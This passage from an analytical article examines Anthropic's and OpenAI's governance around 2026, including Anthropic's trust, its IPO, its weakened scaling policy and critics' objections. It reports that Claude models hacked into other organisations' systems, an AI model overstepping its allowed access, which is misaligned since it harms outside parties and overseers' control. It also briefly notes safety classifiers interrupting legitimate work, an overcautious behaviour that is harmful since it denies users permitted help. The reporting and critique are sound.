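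OpenAI had already been cautious when it launched an earlier Astra model at the start of September, warning customers that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told customers to expect fewer interruptions from its new models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interruptions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Better classifiers could explain the reduction without any loss of safety. But Anthropic made the more commercial promise even though its trustees are more independent, so the two companies' governance structures alone don't predict how cautious each will be.

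People who worked on safety at OpenAI have described it less favourably. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson argued that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that people determined to get round a rule will find a way. The safety committee depends on such employees for information, so if they leave or think it is risky to speak up, the committee may never hear about a model it ought to stop.

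### Has Anthropic's trust ever acted?

The closest thing to an example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected organisations access to Mythos. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay a wider release for several months. But he added that this was "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". The delay therefore doesn't show that the trust could stop the founders if Anthropic were behind its competitors.

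Published accounts of the June shutdown describe how Amodei and other staff dealt with the government, but not any action by the trustees. The trustees may have acted anyway, since the trust has no duty to make public filings and private advice would leave no public trace. In any case, they could hardly have changed the board in the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave Anthropic.

A better test came in February 2026, when Anthropic had time to consult the trustees before revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The new version dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Under earlier versions, the board approved changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could advise against a change but not veto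 it. Judging by Anthropic's April announcement, their appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The trustees may have accepted the weaker limit on the company, or they may have objected and failed to prevent the change.

Under the old commitment, if Amazon or Google had pressed Anthropic to continue with a risky model, executives could have answered that the company's published policy required them to stop. Now they have to justify each pause on its merits.

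### Critics at the listing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, joined scientists, lawyers and technology executives in publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

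The signatories disagree about much else. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon is known for urging faster progress. Some have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Claude, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts and corporate control, have no obvious commercial stake.

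Anthropic's change to its scaling policy supports the charge that it weakened its pledges. The prospectus supports the charge about racing, since thezvi found that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Neither shows that shareholders caused the policy change. Anthropic dropped the commitment nine months before it had public investors, and fear of falling behind OpenAI would be enough to explain the decision. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept pushing ahead, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

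In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of complaints that included one about how Anthropic reported its own incidents. After Claude models hacked into other organisations' systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic did disclose the incidents, but first described them in the way least damaging to its product. Votes and trustees can do little about this kind of bias, because the people who write such a letter know far more about the model than the board does.

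Amodei replied to Calvin with his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying Mythos, refusing the Pentagon's terms and declining to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed that the losses were substantial. These decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a mission statement, although Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find another motive for each.

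Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the November statement. Amodei came closest to a public answer at the Nasdaq opening bell the next day, when he said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). NPR reported that he also promised not to bend to business or political pressure.

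That pledge goes further than the prospectus, in which Mowshowitz found no promise to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. No contract or charter provision is known to bind Anthropic to it. Shareholders could try to sue if Amodei did not mean the pledge when he made it, but courts often treat such general assurances as too vague to mislead investors. The seven founders, who include Amodei, are best placed to hold him to his word because any four of them control the Class F vote.
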